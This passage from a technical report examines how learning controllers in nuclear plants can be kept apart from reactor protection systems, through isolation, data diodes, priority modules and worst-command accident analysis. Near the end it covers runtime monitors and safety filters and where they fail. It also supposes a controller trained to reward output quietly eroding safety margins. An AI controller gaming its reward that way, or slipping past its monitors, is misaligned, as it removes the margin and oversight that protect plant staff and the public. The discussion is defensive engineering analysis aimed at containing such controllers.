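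| IAEA SSR-2/1, Requirement 64 | Designers must prevent interference by separation, by avoiding interconnections or by functional independence. Equipment that supplies a shared signal counts as part of the protection system. |
| IEC 60709 | Physical distance, barriers and electrical isolation must keep a failure in one system or channel from spreading to another. |

None of these rules forbids connecting the two systems. Criterion 24 requires only that interconnection not "significantly" impair safety, so designers have to justify each connection separately.

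The rules also deal mostly with single failures. The introduction to the American criteria still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that need further definition. This gap is important for learning controllers because two computers running the same learned rule on the same readings will make the same mistake at the same time. A spare computer therefore protects against a broken circuit board but not against an error in the rule.

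The edition of the IEEE standard that applies to an American plant depends on the plant's age. According to the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), plants with construction permits from 1971 to May 1999 may follow either the 1991 edition or its predecessor, IEEE 279. Older plants may keep to their original licensing terms, and later applications must meet the 1991 edition. The same notice proposes adding the 2018 edition, with a new requirement to address common-cause failures. The IAEA revised SSR-2/1 in 2016, and IEC 60709 reached its third edition in 2018. The NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) calls IEC 60709 useful but does not accept it as a means of complying with American rules.

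Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the NRC proposed in July 2026 to let applicants deviate from the General Design Criteria without requesting an exemption. If the proposal is adopted, Criterion 24 would be closer to a default than a fixed requirement, and the strength of the separation would depend more on what each applicant could justify.

NRC guidance for non-power facilities, such as small research reactors, starts from the principle that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk without separating the protection system from other equipment. A successful trial of a learning controller on a research reactor such as Purdue's therefore does not necessarily test the separation a power plant needs.

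### Power supplies, rooms and cables

A wrong voltage can do more harm than a loss of power, since the rods go in when the current stops. Suppose a power supply in the controller's cabinet fails and puts 120 volts on a signal wire that normally carries five. If the wire runs straight back to a protection channel, the surge could burn out the channel's electronics and leave its output stuck at "no trip".

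To prevent this, each protection channel has its own battery-backed supply, and an isolation device sits wherever a signal leaves the channel for the control system. One common type turns the signal into light, sends it across a small gap or along a fibre, and turns it back into a voltage. Engineers test the device by applying the highest voltage the controller's side could plausibly deliver, then checking that the protection channel still works properly.

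The isolation device has to meet the standards of the more important of the two systems it connects, or the isolator would become the weak point. GE Hitachi uses three safety classes for the BWRX-300, and a fourth group with no safety class. The primary protection system is in Class 1 and its backup in Class 2, while much of the reactor's normal control equipment is in Class 3. An isolator between a learning controller in Class 3 and the primary protection system would therefore belong in Class 1, even if it only sent the controller a temperature reading.

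Electrical isolation does not protect cables from fire. On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam that sealed a cable opening. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Unit 1 lost its emergency core cooling systems, and the operators used pumps meant for other purposes to keep the core covered with water. Cables for redundant equipment ran close enough together for one fire to reach them all.

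The NRC afterwards tightened its fire rules. For redundant shutdown equipment in older plants, the rules allow a barrier that withstands fire for three hours. If the area has fire detectors and automatic extinguishers, a one-hour barrier or 20 feet (6 metres) of clear space is also acceptable. Ordinary cable routes need less separation. In American plants, open trays that serve different channels are typically three feet apart horizontally and five feet apart vertically.

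A controller that reads all four protection channels complicates this layout because its cables run into four areas that designers try to keep apart. If a control cable shares a tray with one channel's cables, it generally has to meet the same separation rules as that channel, and it can't then run alongside another channel's cables. Otherwise a fault or fire could spread along it from one channel to the next. Optical fibre doesn't carry electrical faults, but the hole it passes through still needs a fire seal.

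### Data links and the Browns Ferry network failure

A digital link can cause problems even when it is electrically sound, because a malformed message arrives at a normal voltage. If a protection channel had to wait for a reply from the controller before finishing its calculation, a frozen controller would freeze the channel too. The NRC's draft guidance therefore calls for independence of data communications as well as electrical and physical independence. Everything between the sensor and the actuator has to work without depending on external systems or on the performance of any one channel.

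The simplest way to meet this requirement is to let data flow only out of the protection system. A data diode does this in hardware, with a light source on the protection side and a light detector on the controller's side. A programming error can't reverse the flow, because the protection side has no receiver. The NRC's draft lists a hardware one-way device as one acceptable way to keep outsiders from reaching safety systems electronically.

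One-way links are awkward to use because most network software expects a reply to each batch of data and stops sending if none comes. The sending side of a diode therefore needs a program that generates those replies locally. It often transmits everything more than once, since the link cannot carry back a report of a missing message. A firewall avoids these difficulties by allowing traffic both ways and blocking whatever its rules prohibit, but a mistake in those rules or in the software that applies them can let unwanted traffic through. Neither device stops a fault that a technician carries across on a laptop during maintenance.

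Controllers that share a network can fail together, as they did at Browns Ferry on 19 August 2006. The NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007) describes how Unit 3, a boiling-water reactor, lost both of the pumps that circulate water through its core. The controllers that set the pumps' speeds had stopped responding. A controller in the system that purifies water returning from the turbine had failed at the same time, and all of these controllers were on one plant network.

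The network sent many messages to every device, and each device had to spend time reading a message before discarding it. Under heavy enough traffic, a device falls behind or locks up. Staff reproduced the failure by testing the pump controllers at traffic levels that the plant's 10-megabit-a-second network could carry. They disconnected the pump controllers of Units 2 and 3 from the network, then developed firewalls to limit traffic to vulnerable equipment.

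Nobody established where the traffic came from. The water-purification controller may have flooded the network, or traffic from elsewhere may have affected it too. In a letter to Congress, the NRC (2007) said the source remained unknown, but that it had ruled out an outside attack because the controllers had no remote access.

The letter also reports that all safety systems worked as designed and that operators shut the reactor down from 40% power. This is good evidence that the protection system can keep working through a network failure among ordinary controllers. It is weaker evidence about the automatic trip, because the operators shut the reactor down first, as their procedure required. Losing the pumps had left the core with too little flow for its power, a condition in which a boiling-water reactor can become unstable.

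The control failures are the more troubling part of the event. The plant had two circulation pumps, and the failed purification controller had two redundant processors, but one network problem disabled all of them. A learning controller that gathers hundreds of readings and commands several machines would probably be connected to such a network. Even with a data diode in front of the protection system, a flood of messages could make several machines malfunction at once, and the protection system would have to handle the combined effects.

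### Shared sensors

Every extra sensor needs another opening in a pipe or another place near the core, so the control system often uses the protection system's measurements. An isolated output stops the controller from damaging the channel that supplies the reading, but a bad reading can still make both systems respond incorrectly.

A hypothetical plant has four neutron channels, A to D, and trips when any two read 109% of full power. The controller takes its power reading from channel A and adjusts power to hold that reading at 100%. Then a fault makes channel A read 10% below the true value.

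| Stage | True power | Channel A reads | Channels B, C and D read | Controller's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 100% | 100% | 100% | Holds the rods still |
| Just after the fault | 100% | 90% | 100% | Withdraws rods to raise power |
| At the trip setpoint | 109% | 98% | 109% | Is still withdrawing rods |
| If no trip occurred | 111% | 100% | 111% | Stops, with its target apparently met |

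By working correctly throughout, the controller has pushed the reactor past its trip setpoint. The same fault has removed channel A's vote, so at least two of channels B, C and D must now vote to trip the reactor.

IEEE 603 also requires the remaining channels to cope with a separate random failure. If channel C fails too, B and D can still trip the reactor, so the four-channel plant meets the requirement. A three-channel plant with two-out-of-three voting does not, because losing channel A, like putting a channel in bypass, leaves only two channels, and both must work to trip the reactor.

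If each healthy channel has a 1% chance of failing silently, the four-channel plant misses the trip about 3 times in 10,000 after channel A's fault, and the three-channel plant about 200 times in 10,000. If the fault occurs once in 20 years, the four-channel plant would miss the resulting trip about once in 67,000 years, and the three-channel plant about once in 1,000 years. Both rates are worse than the ordinary chance of a missed trip would suggest, because the fault that removes a vote also makes the trip necessary.

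Maintenance can use up the spare channel. If technicians have bypassed channel D when channel A fails, a further failure of C leaves only one vote. Under IEEE 603, the plant can reduce the number of votes it needs while a channel is in bypass, set the bypassed channel to "trip", or stop feeding the shared signals to the controller.

Engineers can also keep the bad reading from moving the rods. One method feeds all the readings into a selector that passes on a middle value. With readings of 90, 100, 100 and 100, the controller receives 100 and does nothing. For reactor power, the selector can instead pass on the highest reading. A channel that fails low then has no effect, while one that fails high makes the controller reduce power, so the plant generates less electricity but is usually safe. Neither method helps if several sensors drift together because somebody calibrated them against the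 same faulty instrument.

The effect of a false reading is much harder to predict with a learning controller, which may combine dozens of measurements. A false value in one may change its response to all the others. Training on examples with faulty sensors might teach it to disregard a channel that disagrees with its neighbours, which would be better than relying on channel A alone. But if the controller was trained only on healthy sensors, its training included no such disagreements, and its response to one could be anything.

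The selector therefore needs to be fixed logic that comes before the learned rule. If the learning controller receives all four raw readings and chooses among them itself, the plant loses this barrier. Giving the controller its own sensors is safer but more expensive. In either case, the safety analysis should probably assume that one false reading can produce the worst command available to the controller, unless someone shows otherwise.

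### Shared actuators

Control rods are the easiest case. In a typical pressurised-water plant, opening the trip breakers also cuts the current that the normal drives need, so the controller cannot withdraw the rods even if it still sends withdrawal commands.

Pumps and valves are harder because many of them need power to do their protective job. Suppose the control system also uses an emergency cooling water valve for routine filling. During an accident, the protection system commands the valve to open while the controller commands it to close. A priority module, a small circuit just ahead of the valve's motor, passes on the protective command and blocks all others. When there is no protective command, the module lets the controller's command through.

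The module can be simple. If the protection system, its backup, the operator and the controller can each send "open", "close" or nothing, there are 81 combinations, and an engineer can test all of them in an afternoon. The module belongs to the protection system and has the same safety class, because a fault in it could block every command to the valve. Plants normally give each actuator its own module so that one fault does not disable several actuators.

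Priority logic works only if the designers have ranked the commands correctly, because the priority module will carry out the top-ranked command even if it is the wrong one. Ranking is difficult when two protective functions require the same valve to be in opposite positions. At Fukushima, closing the isolation condenser valves would have contained a leak, but it also stopped the cooling.

A learning controller can also leave a machine in poor condition to carry out a protective command. Large motors tolerate only a few starts in quick succession before their windings overheat. A controller that switches a pump on and off for an hour may leave it unable to start, or may half empty the tank it draws from. A trial-and-error controller could easily learn to do this if its reward function gave no weight to motor temperature or stored water. Limits on switching would help, but giving the controller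 no access to the emergency pump and its tank removes the problem.

### CANDU reactors

Canada's CANDU reactors keep control and shutdown further apart than most designs. The control system, called the regulating system, adjusts power mainly by changing the amount of ordinary water in compartments inside the core. It has no part in the two fast shutdown systems. In the common CANDU 6 design, Shutdown System 1 drops 28 neutron-absorbing rods into the core from above. Shutdown System 2 uses pressurised helium to inject a gadolinium solution, another strong absorber, through pipes in the side.

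Each of the two shutdown systems can stop the chain reaction alone. Each has its own sensors and three channels, two of which must vote for a shutdown to trigger it, and the two systems' equipment is in different parts of the plant. Under Canadian practice, each system should fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. If the failures were fully independent, both systems would fail together no more than once in a million demands.

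The main reason for having two is that the core's reactivity rises when it loses coolant, an effect called positive void feedback. A CANDU keeps its moderator, the heavy water that slows neutrons, in a large cool tank. The coolant is hot heavy water that flows past the fuel in separate tubes crossing the tank. If a pipe breaks and the coolant boils away, the moderator is still there and the chain reaction continues. Losing coolant from the whole core adds roughly 1,000 to 1,500 pcm of reactivity. The delayed neutron fraction is only about 580 pcm, so complete voiding would take the reactor well past prompt critical.

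A large pipe break in a CANDU reactor empties coolant from only part of the core at first, but it can still add several hundred pcm of reactivity in a second or two. The regulating system's water compartments can remove only about 14 pcm a second. In most light-water reactors, losing the coolant also means losing the moderator, which tends to shut the reactor down even if the trip fails. A CANDU doesn't have this effect and relies on a second fast shutdown system instead.

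The excursion is slow enough for shutdown systems that act within about two seconds to limit it. A neutron generation lasts about 0.0009 seconds in a CANDU, roughly 10 to 45 times longer than in a light-water reactor. At 100 pcm beyond prompt critical, power therefore grows by a factor of e about every 0.9 seconds, compared with every tenth of a second in the earlier light-water example.

Void feedback explains why CANDU reactors have a second shutdown system better than it explains why shutdown is separate from control. Canadian engineers began to insist on that separation after a 1952 accident at the NRX research reactor, where operator errors and shutdown rods that failed to go in led to a power surge and damaged the core. Early CANDU power reactors still had only one shutdown system in the modern sense. *Reactivity Control*, a training text, lists "moderator dump" beside shutoff rods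 and poison injection as a means of shutdown. Dumping the moderator, which is heavy water, stops the reaction, but too slowly for a large pipe break. The Bruce station, which started up in the late 1970s, was the first with two independent fast systems.

CANDU reactors are the closest precedent for a learning controller, because computers have regulated them since around 1970. Their safety analysis includes accidents in which the regulating system adds reactivity, and it relies on either of the two shutdown systems to end them. A learning controller in the same role would be less predictable than the existing software, but the safety argument would have the same form and would still have to show that the controller could not add reactivity faster than the analysis assumed.

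### Influence through operators

A learning system that only displays advice can still affect the protection system through the operators, even if no cable connects the two. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the protection system automatically tripped the reactor and started emergency cooling. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing water. But the operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the coolant's pressure, and concluded that the system had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

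The Three Mile Island accident involved no learned software, but it shows that one misleading indication can persuade trained people to undo a protective action that has worked. A learning system's error could be more convincing than a water gauge's, because the system might add a forecast and a recommended action to the wrong reading. A learning system could also have helped at Three Mile Island by flagging that the falling pressure was inconsistent with a system full of water. Criterion 24 addresses neither possibility, because it applies to components and interconnections, not to people reading a screen.

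Advice can also cause delay. At Browns Ferry in 2006, the procedure required operators to trip the reactor once both pumps had stopped. If an adviser had forecast that the core would stay stable for ten minutes and recommended restarting the pumps, an operator who paused to consider this would have left the reactor in the condition the procedure was meant to end. The automatic trip would still have acted if a reading crossed its setpoint, but the benefit of an earlier manual trip would have been lost.

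The best barrier against bad advice from a learning system is to leave the operators little to decide. If a trip needs nobody's consent, and nobody can reset it until the protective action has finished, bad advice can't easily stop it. The BWRX-300's target of 72 hours without operator action after a design-basis accident would give people time to discover that the advice was wrong. Many older plants rely on operators much sooner, for example to change the source of emergency cooling water when a tank runs low. Advice matters more at those plants, which makes it more important to lock bypass switches and to have displays that take their readings directly from the protection system. Operators need to be able to compare the advice with measurements that the learning system hasn't processed.

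The consultancy Adelard expects that operators may have to supervise AI systems and diagnose faults in them as they emerge, and it recommends designing the interface so that people trust the software to the right degree. It also lists help during error and fault recovery among the potential uses of AI. Operators would find it hard to supervise an AI while relying on its help after a trip. In the first minutes, they face a flood of alarms and have the most use for advice, but the least time to check it. Unless a plant has shown in simulator exercises that its crews catch bad advice under these conditions, switching the AI adviser off when the reactor trips seems the sounder choice.

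An AI adviser's safety class may not reflect its influence on operators. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) found in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the requirements for an AI system depend on its function and safety class, and that nuclear plants were then using AI only for work unrelated to safety. An adviser that issues no commands could easily end up in the lowest class and receive the lightest checks, even if operators consult it about emergency cooling.

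People can also carry an error into the protection system during routine work. In a typical pressurised-water plant, staff check the neutron detectors each day against a calculation of the reactor's heat output, and adjust the detectors if the two differ too much. The calculation uses the feedwater flow. Muhlheim and colleagues include virtual sensors, which estimate a quantity from other measurements, among the potential uses of AI. If a learned virtual sensor underestimated the feedwater flow and made the calculated heat output, for example, 5% too low, staff would adjust all four detector channels to match.

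Every channel now reads 5% below the true power, so the trip set at 109% occurs at a true power of about 115%. In the Westinghouse example, this error would use nearly six of the nine points of margin, of which only two were meant for errors in the heat measurement. Four-way voting does not detect the error, because all four channels agree. The error is present even though the isolators and data diodes are intact and every technician has followed the procedure. To catch it, the plant needs a second estimate of heat output that does not use the learned model, and staff have to compare the two estimates before they adjust anything.

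## Limiting the harm of the worst possible command

A learning controller moves the control rods even when every isolator and data diode is intact. Separation keeps the trip working, but the trip must also be fast enough to protect the fuel from whatever the controller has already done. Engineers can check this without knowing anything about the learned rule. They assume the controller may issue any command its actuators can carry out, look for the command that brings the fuel closest to damage, and show that the protection system still keeps the fuel within its limits.

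Adelard describes this approach as tolerating every possible output of the AI. Nothing in the plant checks whether a command is correct, so the engineers have to know the full range of commands in advance. The range may be set by the number format (a 16-bit integer has only 65,536 values), by ordinary software that caps the output, or by a physical stop on a valve. Every combination of outputs has to be safe, so Adelard expects the approach to work only where the outputs are simple or constrained by hardware. Where it works, it also covers a controller that keeps learning in service, because nothing the controller learns can produce a command outside the range. Adelard would restrict controllers that learn in service to uses of this kind.

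### What the actuators can do

This method suits reactor control better than most uses of AI because the machines that carry out the commands are slow. Westinghouse's *Markup of DCD Revision 18* (2011), a revised accident analysis, gives the limits for the AP1000, a large pressurised-water reactor. The reactor's control rods move in groups called banks, and magnetic latches lift them in small steps. At top speed, a rod takes nearly four minutes to travel the height of the core.

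| Limit | What it bounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rod speed | How fast the controller can add reactivity | 45 inches (114 cm) a minute in the AP1000 |
| Rod grouping | How many rods can move out together | Two banks at most, in a fixed order, in the AP1000 |
| Rod worth, the reactivity a rod holds down while it is in the core | How much reactivity the controller can add in total | Rules on how far in the rods may sit at each power level |
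| Withdrawal blocks (a type of interlock) | How long a withdrawal can continue | AP1000 rods stop moving out when two of four channels read too high |
| Valve travel and pump capacity | How much cold water or steam flow the controller can call for | A fully open feedwater valve can pass no more |

The rate at which reactivity rises equals rod speed multiplied by rod worth per inch. One of Westinghouse's cases assumes a rate of 75 pcm per second, which corresponds to 100 pcm per inch at top rod speed. Westinghouse chose its highest rate to exceed the rate that the two strongest banks could produce together.

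The limit on rod speed matters most. If the housing of a rod drive broke, the pressure in the reactor would throw the rod out of the core. Westinghouse calculates that at full power, early in a fuel cycle, this would add 370 pcm of reactivity almost at once. Power would peak after 0.14 seconds, but the other rods would not start to fall until 0.93 seconds, and up to a tenth of the fuel at the hottest spot could melt. A controller withdrawing rods at 75 pcm a second would take about five seconds to add the same amount.

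A limit only counts if the controller can't change it, so a maximum speed stored as a setting in the controller's own computer does not qualify. The equipment that enforces the limit also needs a high enough safety class. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, for a large pressurised-water reactor developed in France and Germany, describes a function that blocks automatic rod withdrawal after a rod has dropped into the core. The analysts ignore this function when they calculate the effects of a dropped rod, because it is not safety equipment.

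### Uncontrolled rod withdrawal

Nuclear engineers analysed the worst control rod command long before anyone proposed a learning controller. "Uncontrolled rod withdrawal" is a standard accident analysed in a plant's safety report, and the calculation is the same whether the cause is a failed circuit, an operator's mistake or a neural network.

In this analysis the rods keep moving out until the reactor trips. Westinghouse assumes that the neutron trip acts at 118% of full power, that every delay is as long as possible and that the most effective rod sticks outside the core. Analysts for the EPR tested withdrawals from a single rod assembly to the fastest bank, at three power levels and at both ends of the fuel cycle. They counted equipment outside the protection system only where it made the accident worse. The reactor passes only if the core keeps a margin to the boiling crisis, the centre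 of the fuel does not melt, and the cladding stretches by no more than 1%.

The standard withdrawal case depends on how plants control their rods. An early version of the NRC's *Uncontrolled Control Rod Assembly Withdrawal at Power* specifies a whole bank for pressurised-water reactors but a single rod for boiling-water reactors "with current control modes". A learning controller that could move several rods at once in such a boiling-water reactor would need a new analysis.

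### A worked example

A short calculation shows how much the speed limit contributes. If one assumes that the prompt neutrons adjust instantly to any change in reactivity, the point-kinetics equations reduce to the prompt-jump equation:

dn/dt = n (dρ/dt + λρ) / (β − ρ)

The first term in the bracket is the immediate effect of the moving rod. The second is the slower growth from reactivity the rod has already added. Both effects get stronger as ρ approaches β, because the divisor shrinks. For a rod that adds reactivity at a constant rate r to a steady reactor, the solution is:

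n/n₀ = exp(−λt) × (1 − rt/β)^−(1 + λβ/r)

Suppose the reactor starts at full power with β at 650 pcm and λ at 0.08 per second. The trip begins at 118% of full power, the rods take effect 2.5 seconds later, and there is no temperature feedback.

| | 10 pcm a second | 100 pcm a second |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 118% power | 7.7 s | 0.96 s |
| Reactivity added by then | 77 pcm | 96 pcm |
| Reactivity added when the trip takes effect | 102 pcm | 346 pcm |
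| Highest power, relative to the start | 1.27 | 2.4 |

With the same setpoint and delay, power overshoots the setpoint by 9 percentage points in the slow withdrawal and by about 120 in the fast one. At roughly 220 pcm a second, the core would become prompt critical before the rods took effect. Peak power also depends on the state of the fuel. Westinghouse's analysis of ejected rods uses a β of only 440 pcm for the end of a fuel cycle. With that value, power in the faster withdrawal would reach 4.3 times its starting level.

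Real feedback lowers these peaks considerably. At 75 pcm a second, the equation predicts that power will reach 118% after 1.3 seconds. In Westinghouse's simulation, which has strong feedback, this takes 6.6 seconds. By then the rods have added about 500 pcm, and the warming core has cancelled most of it. The rods start to fall at 7.5 seconds, and the margin to the boiling crisis is smallest 0.2 seconds later. Heat also takes time to leave the fuel pellets, so the water never receives the full effect of a brief neutron peak.

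### The worst withdrawal is not the fastest

In a slow rod withdrawal, the neutron trip may never act. When the rods add 3 pcm of reactivity a second in Westinghouse's simulation, feedback keeps power from climbing quickly, and the reactor trips only after 524 seconds, on coolant temperature. The AP1000 compares the temperature rise across the core with a setpoint that changes with pressure, coolant temperature and power distribution.

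Slow rod withdrawals give heat time to reach the fuel surface and the water. For a core starting at 60% power with weak feedback, Westinghouse reports that the fuel stays within its limits at every withdrawal rate, but the margin to the boiling crisis varies. Above about 14 pcm a second, the neutron trip acts first, and the margin shrinks as the withdrawal gets slower. Below that rate, the temperature trip acts first, and the margin grows as the withdrawal gets slower. Below about 3 pcm a second, the margin shrinks again because safety valves on the steam generators open and slow the rise in coolant temperature, which delays the trip.

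Testing the fastest command is therefore not enough for a learning controller. Westinghouse gives a single rate for each of its cases, but a learning controller could withdraw rods, pause and resume in any pattern. The controller's designers would need either an argument that no pattern is worse than a steady withdrawal or a computer search for worse patterns.

Analyses of some standard accidents also include a model of the controller. If a bank of rods drops into the core, power falls and the ordinary control system withdraws other rods to restore it. In the AP1000, the withdrawal starts after 0.4 seconds and power peaks at 21.7 seconds. The EPR analysts calculate the overshoot from the controller's known rule, and they add a faulty detector that makes the controller withdraw the rods too much. If a learned rule replaced the known one, that calculation would no longer describe the plant,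 and the analysts would have to assume the worst response the actuators allow.

### One fault that moves several machines

US Criterion 25 requires the protection system to cope with any single malfunction of the reactivity controls, so engineers have to decide what a single malfunction can do. They have been wrong before, as when the safety report for the Salem plant said that only multiple failures could withdraw one control rod on its own. In 1993 a single rod withdrew at Unit 2, and the plant's owner decided to treat the cause as a single failure, according to PSE&G's *Licensee Event Report*. The NRC's *Rod Control System Failure and Withdrawal of Rod Control Cluster Assemblies* (1993) warned other owners of Westinghouse reactors about the same weakness. Withdrawing a single rod can be dangerous because it heats one region of the core while average power changes little.

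Learning controllers make it harder to define a single malfunction, since part of their appeal is that they can coordinate several machines. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) proposes this kind of control for a salt-cooled reactor. It cites work by Bae and colleagues, who trained software to switch coolant pumps and steam generators during start-up.

The NRC's draft guide *7.7 Control Systems* (2015) calls for its reviewers to confirm that no failure of a control component, including a software design error, makes conditions worse than those in the accident analysis. The guide does not require reviewers to consider "multiple independent failures", but three wrong commands from one learned rule are not independent. The analysis should treat them as one failure and include all three effects at once.

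Suppose a controller adds 10 pcm of reactivity a second by withdrawing rods while it opens the turbine valves and increases the feedwater flow. The extra cooling lowers the coolant temperature by 0.3 °C a second. If each degree of cooling adds 40 pcm, as it might late in a fuel cycle, the cooling contributes another 12 pcm a second. The total of 22 pcm a second is well within the range that Westinghouse analysed for rods alone. In the worked example, that rate would raise power to about 1.36 times its starting level.

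But the instruments would read differently, because an ordinary rod withdrawal warms the coolant and here the coolant gets colder. Colder, denser water at the edge of the reactor vessel also stops more neutrons from reaching the detectors outside, so the detectors read low. The EPR analysts allow for this effect in their study of dropped rods. Colder water also improves the margin to the boiling crisis, so the combination may be harmless. The rod analysis alone can't show whether it is, because it covers the amount of reactivity but not the delay in the trip.

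Engineers also cannot simulate every combination of commands. Three machines with ten settings each have 1,000 combinations at any moment, and ten successive choices make 10³⁰ sequences. Engineers need bounds that cover large groups of sequences at once, and these are much easier to find if the learned rule commands only the rods and conventional controllers handle the feedwater and turbine.

It is also unclear how pessimistic such an analysis has to be. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2021) notes that digital systems can combine functions that used to run on separate equipment, and that software has too many failure modes to predict them all. It treats a common-cause failure from a hidden design defect as beyond the events a plant must be designed for, so analysts may use realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones. Commenting on a draft of this guidance, Burzynski (2020,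 *Comment on FR Doc # 2020-00350*) objected that its treatment of unwanted actions by non-safety equipment lacked a clear regulatory basis. Pessimistic assumptions seem more appropriate for a learning controller, because nobody can fully specify the rule it follows and a wrong command is therefore to be expected during the life of the plant.

### Starting states and lost margin

Accident analyses start from conditions allowed by the plant's operating rules, which limit how far the control rods may be inserted, how unevenly the core may produce power and how close it may come to a boiling crisis. In some accidents, this starting margin is the only protection. In the EPR analysis, a simulated restart of an idle coolant pump at 60% power sends a rush of water through the core and raises power to 75.7%. No reading reaches a trip setpoint, so only the starting margin keeps the fuel safe.

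A learning controller could use up this margin without issuing an alarming command. If its reward function rewards electricity output and penalises only trips, training will favour running close to the setpoints. Small disturbances that would otherwise die away would then trip the reactor. The controller could also hold average power at 100% while producing too much of it near the top of the core.

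Even a controller that works correctly can hide a growing problem. Pressurised-water reactors run with boron dissolved in the coolant. In one standard accident, pure water dilutes the boron, which adds reactivity. In Westinghouse's analysis, a reactor under manual rod control warms up and trips after 180 seconds. Under automatic control, the rods move in to compensate and power stays steady. Operators get an alarm that the rods are too far in. If they do nothing, the reactor loses its shutdown margin about five and a half hours (19,680 seconds) later, which means the rods still outside the core can no longer be relied on to shut it down and keep it shut down.

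The worst-command method therefore needs something other than the learning controller to keep the plant within its operating limits. Otherwise, the accident analysis would depend on the controller. Separate instruments could track rod positions, the power distribution and the margin to the boiling crisis, and transfer control to a conventional system if any of these left its allowed range.

### How often the protection system has to act

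The worst-command method deals with what happens after a bad command and leaves open how often bad commands occur. A demand is an event in which the protection system has to act. If D is the number of demands a year and q is the chance that protection fails on each one, the rate of unprotected events is:

F = D × q

With q at 1 in 10,000, the rate depends on the controller as follows:

| Demands a year | Unprotected events at one reactor |
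|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 years |

The protection system is identical in every row. A fleet of 100 reactors with ten demands a year each would have an unprotected event about once a decade. The NRC's *Issue 75 Generic Implications ATWS Events Salem Nuclear Plant* explains that in such an event, the failed trip could rupture the coolant system or distort the emergency cooling valves, and the core would melt.

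Many unprotected events would end less badly than the worst case. A diverse backup or an operator may shut the reactor down, as the operators did at Salem in 1983, and negative feedback limits the power in the meantime. Frequent trips also exercise the equipment, so a sticking breaker is found sooner. If a controller caused ten trips a year, the owner would probably remove it within months. A rise from 0.1 to one demand a year on the protection system is harder to notice and still multiplies the risk by ten. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller causes fewer than 0.1 demands a year would take about 30 reactor-years without a demand.

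The formula also treats q as a fixed property of the protection system. Multiplying the two averages understates the risk when one fault both creates the demand and removes a vote, as in the earlier shared-sensor example.

### Whether the controller's quality matters

One view is that separation makes the quality of the controller irrelevant to safety. This is attractive mainly because nobody can yet prove much about a large neural network, and a safety argument that needs no such proof has fewer ways to be wrong. On this view, if the rods can add at most 75 pcm a second and the trip can handle that, the commands might as well be random. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from a Norwegian research institute, Bye (2026) recommends confining a learned controller to limited inputs and outputs and leaving the consequences of its failure to backup safety systems. The safety claim can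 then rest on the traditional equipment. The NRC's draft guide likewise has reviewers confirm that the accident analysis doesn't rely on any control function. Giving the controller credit for good behaviour could even do harm if an owner used that credit to justify a weaker protection system.

The opposing view is that the controller's quality still matters because it affects what the safety analysis assumes, including how many demands are placed on the protection system, how much margin the plant has when they begin and whether the commands match any case the engineers analysed. Under the same NRC guide, control systems should also limit challenges to the safety systems, and their software should be developed by a process similar to the one for safety software, which would be unnecessary if quality made no difference. Bye also worries about hidden links and unforeseen common-cause failures,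 and concludes that AI should not operate in the control loop without human oversight. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), a study of reactor control with language models, describes a model as inadequate for safety-critical use if it can't plan safe movements within the limits of the actuators.

Adelard argues that even a completely successful worst-command analysis is not enough, because showing that every possible output is safe would justify a random number generator just as well. British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so they would also have to show that the learning controller is preferable to a conventional one.

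The argument that the controller is irrelevant holds only for a single event that starts from an allowed state and involves commands the engineers have analysed. Over the life of a plant, the controller influences how often such events occur and how much margin is left when they do. Owners can count trips, and they could agree in advance to switch the controller off if it caused more than one a year. A gradual loss of margin produces no trips, so they would need instruments outside the controller to detect it.

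## Checking commands before they reach the plant

Instruments that detect a loss of margin are more useful if they can also stop the command that causes it. Engineers can put a check between the learning controller and the actuators to correct bad commands while the plant is still far from a trip. A runtime monitor is a device or program that watches a controller in operation and acts when the controller leaves set bounds. A safety filter is a runtime monitor that alters or blocks commands on their way to the actuators.

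Training a controller to respect safety limits does not replace checking its commands. Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, trained a controller for a simulated salt-cooled reactor with a penalty for breaking temperature limits. They classify the penalty as encouraging the controller to respect the limits, which is weaker than enforcing them. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) reports that how accurately a controller copies an expert is a poor guide to whether it respects a reactor's limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends adding a layer that restricts what the learned controller may do, without trying to verify the controller itself.

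### Inputs, internal state and outputs

In its March 2026 report for the UK regulator, Adelard describes monitors that watch the controller's inputs, its internal state or its outputs, and finds a weakness in each of the three kinds.

An environment monitor checks that the inputs are within the range the controller is designed for. For a reactor, it might check that power is between 50% and 100% and that every coolant pump is running. But each reading can be normal even though the combination never occurred in training. Detecting such combinations takes a monitor built from the training data, and that monitor is about as hard to vouch for as the controller. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors for this purpose. A plant could allow the controller to run only in conditions that engineers have tested, but this gives up much of the controller's ability to handle new ones.

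A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the controller, such as a low confidence score. It is usually part of the learned software or depends on its output, so one flaw can affect both the monitor and the controller. Adelard warns against treating a confidence score as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for AI control of machines including reactors, gives an example from aircraft design. A learned model reported 0.90 confidence in its settings for an airflow simulation, and the simulation then diverged.

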